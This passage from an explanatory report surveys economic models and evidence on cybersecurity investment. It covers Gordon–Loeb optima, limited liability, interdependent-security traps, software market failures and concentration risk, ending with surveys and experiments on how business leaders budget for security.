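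Both optima treat protection as if the company used it up within the period, although a new system can last for years. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* corrects for this and finds that the efficient amount of protection is larger than in the original model. Suppose each dollar's worth of protection in the example costs only 50 cents a year because it lasts. The company should then own $2.16 million of protection instead of $1.24 million, even if it ignores losses to outsiders, at a cost of about $1.08 million a year. A lower annual budget can buy better security, so budgets are a rather poor measure of how well defended a company is.

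### When the possible loss exceeds the firm

The company in that example could pay for all the damage it caused, but many companies can't. The owners of a company worth $50 million can lose only that amount, even if the company causes a $500 million loss and is legally responsible for all of it. They therefore count only $50 million of the possible loss when deciding how much to spend on security.

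Let *v* be 0.02 and keep the same form of *S*. The owners see an expected loss of 0.02 × 50, or $1 million, and their best budget is √1 − 1, which is zero. The first dollar of defence would save them exactly one dollar, and every later dollar less than one. Counting the full $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million and the social optimum is again $2.16 million, which would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to about 0.6%. (Strictly, bankruptcy would have swallowed the money spent on defence anyway, which makes defence slightly cheaper for the owners. Allowing for this raises their best budget from nothing to about $10,000.)

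Greater legal liability can't close this gap, because the company is already liable for the full amount. The owners would count more of the loss only if they had more assets at stake. They would spend about $410,000 if the company were worth $100 million, and would reach the social optimum on their own if it were worth $500 million. The incentive is therefore weakest for small firms that could do very large damage, such as a little-known supplier whose software runs inside thousands of bigger companies.

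Gordon and Loeb deliberately excluded catastrophic losses. Their model assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes, which they thought unrealistic for losses that most people would pay extra to avoid. That aversion would increase spending, while limited liability reduces it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who owns the company. A founder with their life savings in the business may well spend more than the model's optimum, but an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to.

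### When it pays to wait

A company can also postpone spending, and waiting is sometimes the better choice. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can hire security consultants for a year at a non-refundable fee of $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which. The fee is the same if the company hires them a month later.

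If the company hires them now, it expects to save $1.44 million over the year, a net gain of $440,000. If it waits, it hires them only if the savings turn out to be high. It then saves $2.2 million over the remaining 11 months, a net gain of $1.2 million. This happens half the time, so the expected net gain from waiting is $600,000. By waiting, the company loses a month of protection when the savings are high, but avoids paying $1 million to save $480,000 when they are low.

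Better information from elsewhere can make waiting unnecessary. In a second version of the example, the company belongs to a group that shares details of breaches, which lets it predict the level of savings with 85% accuracy. Its best plan is to hire the consultants at once if the prediction is high and wait a month if it is low. This plan is worth $646,000. Accuracy has to be above about 72% for the plan to be worth more than always waiting.

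The advantage of waiting depends on the fee being irreversible and on the company learning something in the meantime. If the company could cancel after a month and pay only for that month, it would do better to start now and stop if the savings were low. If it learned nothing during the month, the delay would cost it $120,000 in expected savings. Waiting can also be worthwhile because a better product may come along. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2017), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, criticise the earlier work for ignoring this, and in their own model new security measures arrive at random times. But they also find that greater uncertainty about the cost of attacks can make a firm more willing to act by halting operations and installing a patch.

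Their other criticism, which matters more for large incidents, is that wait-and-see works only if the company can survive the incident it learns from. If the month of waiting also carried a 1% chance of an additional $16 million loss that the consultants would have prevented, the $160,000 advantage of waiting would disappear. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) examines clustered attacks, which make delay even riskier after a first attack because others may follow soon.

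Waiting is also a very slow way to learn about rare events. If a company thinks its yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, then after ten years without one it should still put the probability of the higher figure at about 48%. The option to wait can therefore justify delaying spending against frequent, moderate losses, because the company soon learns how often they occur. It is a weak reason to delay spending against catastrophes, unless the information comes from other companies' incidents or from testing.

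Losses to outsiders can also change whether it is best to wait. If outsiders would lose as much each month as the company in the consultants example, the combined savings would be either $80,000 or $400,000 a month. Hiring at once would then be worth $1.88 million to the company and outsiders together, and waiting $1.7 million. Waiting is still best for the company but not for society, so the externality affects when organisations spend as well as how much.

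It is hard to tell why real companies delay security spending. After its 2013 data breach, the US retailer Target told investors that it would speed up a planned $100 million investment in more secure payment cards. Gordon and colleagues cite this as a striking example of companies reacting to breaches instead of anticipating them. This reaction fits their theory of rational waiting, but a company that had simply underestimated the risk would have done the same.

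### The function nobody has measured

Every number in these examples depends on the assumed form of *S*. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the Gordon–Loeb model, says there is no absolute procedure for finding out how productive security spending is. In its example, an imaginary manufacturer sorts its databases by value and vulnerability, then spends $1 million at a time as long as each million saves at least as much. For the most vulnerable databases, the guide assumes *S = v/(1 + z)³*, on the grounds that the easiest improvements are available where security is worst.

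The recommended spending depends on which formula is assumed. A database worth $100 million with an 80% chance of a breach has an expected loss of $80 million, and under the guide's formula the manufacturer should spend $3 million on it. With *S = v/(1 + z)*, which the guide uses for its least vulnerable databases, it would spend $8 million. Both amounts are far below the 37% ceiling of about $29 million, so the ceiling doesn't help in choosing between them.

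Measuring *S* is difficult because nobody observes the breaches that defence prevented. Comparing companies doesn't easily solve this, because those that face more attacks tend to spend more, so heavy spending can appear to go with frequent breaches. The best-known attempt is Tanaka and Matsuura's 2005 study of Japanese firms and email viruses, which found that the family *S = v<sup>αz+1</sup>* fitted better than the other family Gordon and Loeb proposed. Willemson calls this evidence "rather remote", because the study compared only those two families and some other function might fit much better. In a connected network, *S* also depends on how well other organisations defend themselves, which a company's own records don't show.

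Without a measured *S*, the models can't be used to tell whether a given organisation underinvests. For example, *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025) cites a median security budget of €4,530 among Italian firms. Where the 37% ceiling applies, that much new spending could be optimal only for a firm with an expected loss of at least about €12,300. A firm with the same budget and a much larger expected loss might be spending far too little, or might have found that further defence would achieve almost nothing. The comparison is also inexact, because the model covers only spending on top of existing defences and assumes no fixed cost to starting, whereas a reported budget usually combines all security spending.

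## Models of connected organisations and shared software

The Gordon–Loeb model leaves out the connections between organisations. When one organisation's spending changes another's risk, the best budget for each depends on what the others spend. Economists treat this as a game and look for its equilibria, the combinations of choices in which no organisation could do better by changing only its own.

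### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats the reliability of a shared system as a public good, one that benefits all users whether or not they contributed to it. He distinguishes three ways individual efforts can combine. Under total effort, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when many users of a free software library search it for bugs. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort, as when an attacker can enter a shared network through any member. Under best shot, it depends on the largest effort, as when one organisation writes a patch that all the others can install.

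Suppose that firms A and B share a system, and that without protection A expects to lose $9 million and B $4 million. Protection at level *x* divides both losses by 1 + *x*, and each unit of protection costs $1 million. On its own, A would choose level 2, where the last dollar spent on protection reduces its expected loss by a dollar. B would choose level 1 for the same reason.

Under total effort, A pays for level 2 and B is a free rider, paying nothing because A has already bought more protection than B would have chosen. The best level would be about 2.6, counting both firms' losses.

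Under weakest link, B stops at level 1, and A has no reason to go further because the extra effort would achieve nothing. Neither firm gets protection without making an effort itself, but the firm with less to lose sets the level for both. The best level would be about 1.55 for each firm. The firms may not even reach level 1, because if either expects the other to stop at 0.5, it will stop there too.

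Under best shot, only one firm needs to pay. If A does, the result is the same as under total effort. But if B has already built protection at level 1, A would have to spend the full $2 million to improve on it, which would cut its expected loss only from $4.5 million to $3 million. So A free-rides on B, even though A has more than twice as much at stake.

*Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* points out that real systems usually combine these cases. In software, one careless programmer can introduce a serious flaw, the search for flaws depends on how many people look, and one good designer can rule out a whole class of flaws. The right remedy depends on the case. A minimum standard for every member suits a network that is only as strong as its weakest member, but it would be a wasteful way to secure a free software library, where paying a few good maintainers would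 probably do more than asking every user to hire a reviewer.

### When protecting alone doesn't pay

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses a problem that can trap even firms with identical interests. One example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but accepts bags transferred from other airlines without screening them again. A company that secures its own network but trusts a partner's connection is in a similar position.

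Let *p* be the chance that an unprotected firm suffers a direct breach, and *q* the chance that an unprotected firm passes a breach on to its partner. Protection costs *c* and stops all direct breaches, but not those passed on by the partner. A breach costs a firm *L*, a loss it can suffer only once.

If neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose *pL* directly. With probability 1 − *p* it escapes a direct breach, and then it still faces the chance *q* of catching one from its partner. Its expected loss is:

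*pL + (1 − p)qL*

With *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 10, that is 4 + 1.2, or 5.2. If one firm protects itself alone, it pays *c* + *qL*. With *c* = 3.5, that is 5.5. These are the expected costs for each combination:

| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm protects** | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| **Firm doesn't protect** | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Each firm minimises its costs by doing what its partner does. If the partner protects, the firm's cost is 3.5 with protection and 4 without, and if the partner doesn't, it is 5.5 with protection and 5.2 without. It is therefore stable for both firms to protect or for neither to, and two rational firms can stay unprotected even though this costs each of them 1.7 more than if both protected.

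Protection is worth less to a firm whose partner is insecure, because some of the breaches it stops would have been followed by one from the partner anyway. It is worth *pL*, or 4, if the partner protects, and *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, or 3.2, if the partner doesn't. The trap exists only when protection costs between 3.2 and 4. Below 3.2, each firm protects whatever the other does. At a cost of 4.5, neither firm would protect even if it were sure the other would, though both would be better off if both did.

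The two situations need different remedies. In the trap, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.3 to one firm makes protection worthwhile for it whatever the other firm does, and the other firm then invests without a subsidy. A credible promise would also work, because neither firm would want to break it. At a cost of 4.5, both firms would want to break a promise, so they need an enforceable contract or a regulator.

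Both firms in the trap are judging their situation correctly. Better information about its own risk wouldn't change either firm's decision, though evidence about its partner's security might. The test suggested earlier, in which researchers see whether leaders spend more after getting better information, could therefore miss this kind of underinvestment.

With more firms the trap becomes harder to escape. If ten firms are all connected and each unprotected one has a 20% chance of infecting each of the others, protection is worth only about 0.5 to a firm that acts alone. At a cost of 3.5, each firm will protect itself only if all nine others do. (In a real network of that size the chance of infection from any one partner would probably be lower.)

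The result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can lose only once. If a second breach costs as much as the first, protection is worth 4 whatever the partner does, both firms buy it at 3.5, and the trap disappears. The assumption is reasonable for a factory that an attack has already shut down, but much less so for a company whose customer records can be stolen twice. In either case the externality remains, because each firm still ignores the harm it passes on.

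### How connections can cause overspending

In the models described so far, one organisation's defence only helps the others. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) shows that when the attacker chooses where to strike, stronger defence at one organisation can shift the attack to other parts of the network. Organisations may then together spend more than the social optimum.

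In a simple example, an attacker will hit one of two identical firms and do $10 million of damage. With no defences, each firm expects to lose $5 million. For $3 million, a firm can buy a measure that makes the attacker prefer the other one. If only one firm buys it, that firm pays $3 million and the other loses $10 million. So both buy it, the attacker is again indifferent between them, and each firm expects to lose $8 million in total, which is $3 million more than if the measure didn't exist.

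This is an extreme case because the measure stops no attacks. If it also blocked more than 60% of attacks when both firms had it, both would be better off buying it. Whether connected organisations spend too much or too little therefore depends partly on what they buy, which a total security budget doesn't show. In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) extend Varian's three cases to include attackers who pick the least protected target. They argue that users often underestimate how much their security strategies depend on one another.

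Fear of a secondary loss can also push spending up. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2022) models banks that share digital infrastructure, where each is tempted to leave its protection to the others. But an attack that impairs a bank's operations may also start a run, in which creditors rush to withdraw their money, and this risk makes the bank invest more. The two pressures don't exactly offset each other, so security across the system still differs from the optimum. Most companies outside banking face no comparable risk, so free-riding is probably less restrained there.

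### Why software makers undersupply security

The maker of a shared product is often best placed to prevent a common-cause failure, but it may earn little by doing so. According to *Economics*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, people started to realise around 2000 that many security failures come from wrong incentives rather than technical errors. Anderson's 2001 paper, *Why Information Security Is Hard*, helped to establish the idea.

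One of his arguments is that buyers can't see how secure a product is. Suppose a secure program is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $50 a copy to supply, while an insecure one is worth $60 and costs $30. The secure program creates more value, $50 a copy against $30. If buyers can't tell them apart and half the programs are secure, they will pay about $80 for either. The maker of the insecure program then earns $50 a copy and the maker of the secure one $30. Makers switch to the insecure version, buyers lower their offers, and eventually the market contains only insecure programs at $60. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

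His other main argument is that a software maker can profit by releasing an insecure product early and improving it after customers have committed themselves. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to leave. The first maker to reach the market can therefore win most of it, while one that spends another year on security may have no customers left to win. A new platform also needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes that harder.

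An independent rating that buyers trusted would help with the lemons problem. It would do less to reduce the pressure on vendors to release software quickly, because a buyer may knowingly prefer the popular product to the secure one. Such a buyer may also ignore the harm a breach would do to its own customers.

The same difficulty arises between a company and its clients. In Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues' *Cyber Security and Ransomware in Financial Markets*, clients can't observe how much a firm invests in protecting them. The firm can try to signal its investment, but in equilibrium it still invests too little. In the model, a minimum level of security or a law that shifts the cost of attacks from clients to the firm would improve matters. To enforce a minimum, a regulator would have to check the investment that clients can't observe, whereas a court applying the liability law would only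 have to establish the loss after an attack.

The theory behind these claims is more persuasive than the measurements. A Lawfare article describes the literature on market failures in cybersecurity as thinly developed and made up mostly of anecdotes and examples. Buyers plausibly can't judge security, but we can't infer from this how much security they would buy if they could.

### What concentration does to risk

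Organisations are drawn to popular products, so many also depend on the same few. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) separates the effect of this dependence into three parts: who gets attacked, how often attacks succeed and how much damage follows.

Attackers prefer large targets because the same work can reach more victims. For years, criminals wrote malware mostly for Windows and very little for Apple's Mac, whose users often took this as proof of better security. One model that Geer and colleagues cite implies that rational criminals would ignore the Mac until it had about a sixth of the market. For example, if defences on the larger system stop four attacks in five and the smaller system has none, a criminal does equally well from either when the smaller one has a sixth of the users. Concentration can therefore protect people who use unpopular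 products, and some of their apparent security is only a lack of interest from attackers.

Relying on large providers can make successful attacks either less or more frequent. Large providers employ specialists and observe attacks across many customers, which helps them recognise new ones. An older study found that antivirus software stopped 62% of malware at first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month. But large providers also face far more attempts, so even a small chance of failure on each one adds up.

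Suppose 1,000 firms each face two attempted attacks a year and stop 90% of them. Each firm has a 19% chance of a breach, so about 190 suffer one in a typical year. They then all move to one provider, which stops 99.99% of attempts but attracts 1,000 a year, so its annual chance of a breach is about 9.5%. If a breach there reaches every client, the move halves each firm's risk and cuts the expected number of victims from 190 to 95. But it also creates a roughly one in ten chance each year that all 1,000 firms are breached at once, which was practically impossible before.

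Each firm was right to move, judging by its own risk. Society also benefits if 1,000 simultaneous failures do no more harm than 1,000 separate ones, but it may be worse off if simultaneous failures do much more harm, for instance because recovery takes longer. A single firm can't prevent that by not moving, since the other 999 would still fail together.

*The Drivers of Cyber Risk*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, used a database of more than 100,000 cyber incidents. It found that incidents cost less at firms that used cloud services, especially when they were relatively small, and more when they hit several organisations at once. The cloud may not have caused the savings, because better-run firms may have moved to it earlier.

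Geer and colleagues chose their cases largely because good data existed, and present them as illustrations rather than a systematic sample. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Economists regard anything above 2,500 as very concentrated. The index suits cloud services reasonably well, but it would probably miss Log4j, because a free component inside other companies' products has no market share.

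A dominant provider has a lot to lose from a breach, which should make it invest, but it may have little to fear from dissatisfied customers if they can't go elsewhere. Lee and Erol, at the New York Fed and Carnegie Mellon University, studied the settlement of tri-party repo, a form of short-term secured lending between financial institutions. After one of the two providers left the market, the other significantly cut its IT-related investment, even as similar firms increased theirs. The findings count against relying on a dominant supplier's self-interest to ensure investment in security, though they are preliminary, concern one small market, and measure IT spending rather than security spending.

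Athey, Gandal and Moore (2026), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, go a little further than Bateman and colleagues. They think the added systemic risk outweighs the gains from better individual defences, and they add that attackers have strong incentives to target the products everyone uses. They measure systemic risk both by product and by firm, using data they assembled themselves. Both measures are useful because a firm can have excellent defences and still depend on a product whose failure would stop thousands of other firms.

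One group of proposals would promote public goods in cybersecurity and reduce the gaps in what buyers and sellers know, and another would use the insurance industry to counter systemic risk. Public goods suit the best-shot case, in which one well-funded effort serves everyone. Better information helps organisations that would avoid a risky product if they could identify it, but it does little to change the behaviour of those that know the risk and leave others to bear the harm.

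An earlier version of the article describes a "disconnect" between high-level acknowledgement of the danger and what firms and policymakers do about it. A firm can sincerely believe that a catastrophe is likely and also find that nothing it could afford would make much difference, so the disconnect alone isn't evidence that leaders misjudge their own interests.

### A model of the whole economy

*Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) models a whole economy in which wages and the numbers of firms and attackers adjust. Firms differ in productivity, and the more productive ones grow larger. Each firm decides how many security staff to hire before it knows whether anyone will attack it.

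An attacker pays a fixed cost to search for firms of a chosen productivity, and may or may not find one. Economists use the same kind of model for employers looking for workers, with the difference that firms here would prefer not to be found. When an attacker does find a firm, it sees how good the defences are and chooses how much effort to put in, up to a limit called attack capacity. With attack strength *a* and defence *d*, the chance of success is:

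*1 / (1 + e<sup>d − a</sup>)*

An attack as strong as the defence succeeds half the time. The chance falls to about 12% if the defence is two units stronger and to about 5% if it is three units stronger. When an attack succeeds, the firm loses 27.5% of its output, all of which goes to the attacker.

In the model, every successful attack also makes all other firms slightly less productive. This loss represents the effects of broken supply chains, payment problems and shared software. Firms ignore this externality when they hire security staff.

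Baksy and Caratelli first fit the model to the US economy of 2000, which they treat as free of cyber attacks. They then add attacks and choose the new parameters to come close to four facts about the 2020s:

| | Target | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses as a share of output | 1.16% | 0.92% |
| Share of firms suffering an incident | 0.67% | 0.62% |
| Indirect losses for each dollar of direct loss | 4.0 | 3.94 |
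| Security staff as a share of employment at the largest firms | 0.46% | 0.44% |

Compared with the economy without attacks, 3.6% fewer firms enter the market, productivity is 0.6% lower and output is about 1.7% lower. Output falls more than productivity because the risk of attack discourages people from starting firms.

In the model, mid-sized firms are the most likely victims, because small firms aren't worth the fixed cost of searching for them and the largest defend themselves too well. The model wasn't fitted to this pattern, but ransomware data roughly match it. In another database, the share of reported US incidents that hit firms with 101 to 1,000 employees rose from about 16% in 2010 to nearly 36% in 2022, though reporting is too incomplete for this to be strong evidence. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the largest firms can still lose the most per incident.

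According to The Teller Window, the New York Fed's online publication, a speaker at one of the bank's events also singled out mid-sized firms, but for a different reason. He said that regulators and others watch the largest financial firms closely, that the smallest 3,000 have handed their defence to capable contractors, and that the thousand in between are more likely to hire vendors who promise to work faster or more cheaply. If he is right, small firms are safer partly because they buy good protection, and the model doesn't account for this. Baksy and Caratelli measure security by counting specialist employees on LinkedIn, so they would miss most protection that firms buy from contractors.

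### Stronger attacks and more frequent ones

Technical change, including AI, could make each attack more powerful or make targets easier to find. Baksy and Caratelli model these effects separately. Doubling attack capacity lowers output by a further 0.75%, while doubling the efficiency with which attackers find firms lowers it by nearly 2%. The number of firms falls by almost 2% in both cases.

Greater attack capacity and easier target-finding have different effects because they expose different firms. Attackers with more capacity concentrate on large firms, which are rewarding but few, so a fivefold rise in capacity raises the share of firms under attack by only about 13%. Output falls by 2.5%, mostly because fewer firms enter the market. When attackers find targets more easily, they hit firms of all sizes. A fivefold improvement in finding targets raises the share under attack almost eightfold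 and cuts output by nearly 7%. About 4.9 percentage points of that fall come from harm to other firms and the cost of extra security.

They also compare two policies, both financed by a tax on firms' revenue. A subsidy for security staff leads firms to hire more of them, so fewer attacks succeed and productivity rises everywhere. Output is highest when the government pays 65% of the cost, which raises security investment by 11.5%. Beyond that, the tax discourages more firms than the added safety attracts. For every dollar that firms spent on security before the subsidy, the government therefore pays about 72 cents and gets 11.5 cents' worth of additional security, so most of the money pays for staff whom firms would have hired anyway.

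Bailouts, which repay attacked firms for part of their losses, lower output at every repayment rate. Firms that expect compensation spend less on defence, so more attacks succeed, and the tax needed to fund the rescues discourages new firms. The British government's £1.5 billion loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover after a cyber attack in 2025 shows that such rescues are a real possibility.

The case for subsidies weakens if attackers gain capacity. With capacity five times higher, output barely changes at low subsidy rates and falls quickly at higher ones, because most of the money goes to large firms that already spend heavily. If attackers instead become five times better at finding targets, the best subsidy rate rises to 80%.

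### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure for harm to other firms comes from a study of one event, NotPetya, which spread unusually far through supply chains. To match it, Baksy and Caratelli set the externality so that an attack on 1% of firms makes every firm about 1% less productive. An ordinary ransomware attack probably spreads much less. If the effect were half as strong, the productivity loss from today's attacks would be about 0.3% instead of 0.6%, before firms and attackers adjusted. The loss when attackers find targets more easily would shrink even more in absolute terms, since most of it comes from this assumption.

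The externality also gives every firm equal weight, so in the model an attack on a small restaurant lowers national productivity as much as an attack on a cloud provider. That is why attacks on large firms do so little harm to others in the model, and partly why subsidies that go to large firms look wasteful. Baker and Lee's model instead weights each firm by its importance to the financial system. If this model used such weights, stronger attacks on large firms might be the worse danger, and protecting those firms might be the best use of a subsidy.

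Baksy and Caratelli assume an unlimited number of potential attackers, who enter whenever a group of firms is profitable to attack. Better defence at large firms therefore drives attackers out of business instead of sending them to smaller firms, which rules out much of the overspending that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. This assumption may be reasonable over decades, but skilled criminals are scarce in the short run and will look for other victims. Subsidising measures that only divert them would then do less good than the model implies, and could do harm.

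Estimates of how often firms suffer attacks also vary widely. The model's target is 0.67% of firms, whereas 55% of the 598 small and medium-sized businesses in a 2016 survey reported an attack in the previous year. The survey probably included many minor incidents, and costly attacks are rarer. But fitting the model to a much higher frequency would mean assuming a much smaller loss per attack to keep total losses the same.

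The model may understate the benefits of bailouts because it assumes that an attacked firm harms others to the same extent whether or not the government compensates it. A rescue that lets a manufacturer keep paying its suppliers might stop a cascade, which is the main argument for bailouts. The model also assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate and that no single event hits thousands of firms at once. It can therefore show how constant, moderate attacks weaken an economy, but its 1.7% loss of output excludes rare catastrophes.

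## What leaders say and do: surveys, filings, interviews and experiments

The evidence suggests that leaders, at least at large companies, mostly take cyber risk seriously but have a poor idea of how large it is or how ready they are for it. The company in Gordon and Loeb's model, by contrast, knows its expected loss and spends on security until another dollar would reduce that loss by less than a dollar. The evidence mostly contradicts the common complaint that leaders treat security as a distraction from the business. Leaders who did so would be expected to rank cyber risk low, refuse requests for money and ignore attacks on other companies.

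### What leaders say in surveys

Beazley (2026), an insurer that sells cyber cover, surveyed 3,500 business leaders in seven countries in January 2026. It found that 82% believed they were prepared for cyber risk, and 78% were confident their company could recover fully from the financial impact of an attack. A third were increasing their security spending, up from 24% in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Risk Tops Global Executive Concerns as AI-Powered Attacks Outpace Defenses* (2026). Beazley thinks many companies overestimate their resilience. It may be right, but these answers measure only confidence, and they don't show how severe an attack the leaders had in mind. A company that can recover from an ordinary incident may not recover from one that also stops its suppliers.

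*The Cyber Continuum* (2026), a survey of 400 business leaders by the law firm CMS, found that 64% were very confident about their preparedness, but only 40% had recently simulated a breach. So at least 24% were very confident without having recently run a simulation, even if everyone who had run one was also very confident.

Leaders also expect to spend more. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) surveyed 3,934 leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. Among security and finance leaders, 84% expected larger security budgets, six percentage points more than a year earlier. The expected increases may be small, though, and preparation lags behind. Plans for keeping the business running through a cyber incident matter most when a product used by many organisations fails, but only 39% of security, risk and operations leaders had fully formalised them. Another 38% were developing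 such plans and 23% weren't developing formal ones, according to Hinton's *Recovery And Insurability* (2026).

PwC also found that only 5% of organisations had fully implemented all seven data protection measures it asked about. This is weaker evidence of neglect, because some of the measures may not be worth the cost for every company.

BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed 500 senior leaders in 2025. More than half ranked AI cyber risks among their organisation's top three, and about 60% believed they had already faced an attack that used AI. Only 5% had significantly increased spending because of AI, and 7% had deployed AI in their defences. The 5% is compatible with PwC's 84% because BCG counted only large increases that companies had already made in response to AI. Some of the delay may be rational, since BCG found that organisations worried about being locked into products that might soon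 be obsolete.

Chief executives have become more worried about cyber threats. PwC (2026) found that 31% of those it surveyed considered their company highly or extremely exposed to a significant financial loss from such threats in the year ahead, up from 24% a year earlier and 21% the year before that. They may still be more hopeful than their security staff. The World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox* reports a poll by the insurer AXIS of 500 chief executives and security chiefs in the United States and Britain. In it, 29.7% of the chief executives were confident that AI would strengthen their defences, against 19.5% of the security chiefs. We can't tell from the poll which group was right.

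All these sponsors gain if readers decide that their own organisations are unprepared. Beazley and AXIS sell insurance, CMS sells legal services, and PwC and BCG sell advice. PwC's report also promotes its managed security services. The samples also lean towards big companies. More than a third of PwC's respondents work for companies with revenues of at least $5 billion, so the results are a poor guide to trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly.

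### What companies tell investors

Companies can face lawsuits over what they tell investors, so their filings might seem more reliable than survey answers. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, describes a study by the London School of Economics and the research institute of Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. The researchers compared the risks that 91 of the 100 largest American companies named in their annual filings in early 2019 and February 2026, using a large language model to sort the risks into categories. Cyber attacks were the most commonly named risk in 2026, when 98% of the companies named them, up from 91% in 2019.

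The largest American companies clearly know about cyber attacks, but the filings are weak evidence that they do much about them. Companies have to disclose their main risks, and naming one has almost no downside and gives them some protection if investors later complain that they weren't warned. Careful and careless companies both name the risk, so readers can't use the filings to tell them apart. The rise since 2019 also amounts to only about six companies.

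Fewer companies named the failure of shared infrastructure. Critical infrastructure outages appeared in 48% of the 2026 filings, down from 53%, even though three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. The drop is only four or five companies and could easily come from how the model sorted the risks. Leaders may also worry more about depending on other companies than their filings show. In interviews for Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), supplier risk emerged as one of the top concerns in governing cyber risk.

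### How security chiefs get their budgets

For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them security chiefs and many at large firms. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants. The participants were probably more committed to security than average, and Moore and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

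Of the participating security chiefs, 81% said upper management supported them, and 88% said their budget had grown. One, whose budget had nearly doubled, had never seen management turn down a request and credited "the hype". About 40% had met some resistance, though often because managers doubted the security team could carry out so many projects at once. Government was the main exception, with much tighter budgets.

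Most interviewees attributed this support to breaches in the news, particularly the one at Anthem, an American health insurer. A breach at another company doesn't by itself change a company's own costs or legal liability, so the Anthem case resembles a test of whether leaders spend more when given better information. They did, which suggests that many had underestimated the risk. But the breach may have been a sign that attackers had become more capable, in which case the old budgets might have suited the old risk. Leaders may also have overreacted.

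Hardly any of these organisations set budgets the way the Gordon–Loeb model requires. Only a few interviewees used a numerical return on investment to decide priorities. One avoided telling the board things like "there's a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" in five years, an expected loss of $800,000 a year, because he thought the argument wouldn't persuade executives. Another called return on investment "a fallacy" in security. Exceptions included a financial firm that tested its software for flaws over nine months and concluded that finding them early saved $1–2 million.

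Most relied instead on industry best practices and on frameworks, structured ways of assessing risks and choosing safeguards. A framework helps a security chief explain a plan to non-technical managers, but it doesn't establish how much the company should spend. It may not even determine which risks the company addresses first. One team often ignored the ten highest risks its framework identified and worked on the eleventh, because it thought that one mattered most. A company that budgets this way doesn't know whether it is spending more or less than its private optimum.

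The interviews give less support to Anderson's argument about markets for lemons. Of the security chiefs interviewed, 85% said they had as much information as they needed to choose between security products, and they valued the experience of other security chiefs most. Their confidence doesn't prove that they chose well. They also had an easier task than an ordinary buyer who has to judge whether an accounting program is safe.

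Boards often can't check what their security chief tells them. Most of the experts interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision* said that boards without expertise often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or ask whether an incident in the news could happen at their company. Some boards rely on the security chief to teach them how to oversee security. Such a board may approve every request without knowing whether the company is spending enough.

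### Experience and near misses

Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2018), in *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*, tested whether leaders correct their misjudgements as they gain experience. They used a computer game in which each player ran an imaginary company for five years. Each year the player chose what share of the IT budget to spend on preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them, up to 5% for each. This spending reduced profits at once and took time to work. Each game included five attacks, and investing early in all three areas was the most profitable strategy. The attacks came at fixed times in the first level and at random in the second. Players had ten minutes for each level and could start again as often as they liked.

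The 38 professionals in the experiment had an average of 15 years' experience in IT and cybersecurity, and the 29 master's students had none. Jalali and colleagues compared the players' best scores and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups at either level of the game.

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students also played more rounds, typically 12 against about nine, so they had more chances to get a good best score. The professionals were people at a cybersecurity conference, not a sample of chief executives. So the game is some evidence that years in the field don't by themselves teach people to invest ahead of attacks, but it doesn't show that top executives are any worse.

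Jalali and colleagues also concluded that the professionals learned through repetition, because those who played more rounds had higher best scores. The correlations were 0.35 in the first level and 0.32 in the second. Among the students, the correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, though the paper doesn't report these as significant. A best score also tends to rise with the number of attempts even when the player learns nothing, so the case for training leaders with such games is weaker than it looks.

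A larger study had a similar result. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) analysed 208 sessions of a tabletop security game with 948 players, including security experts, risk analysts and board-level decision-makers. No group of experts made significantly better decisions than the other players. If this carries over to real decisions, a board that overrules its security chief isn't necessarily making the worse choice.

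Real companies get much less practice than players of a game, so near misses, incidents that could have done serious damage but didn't, ought to be valuable to them. But managers may mistake luck for good defence. Jalali and colleagues note that people judge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind, so managers who know of no major attack on their own organisation are less likely to take the risk seriously. They add that such biases have received little attention in cybersecurity research.

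The evidence on near misses is therefore mostly indirect. Five of the people Moore and colleagues interviewed felt that senior management didn't support them adequately. Their organisations had not had recent problems from weak security and saw no need to go beyond what regulators required. Five is a small number, and some of these organisations may have avoided problems because they faced little risk.

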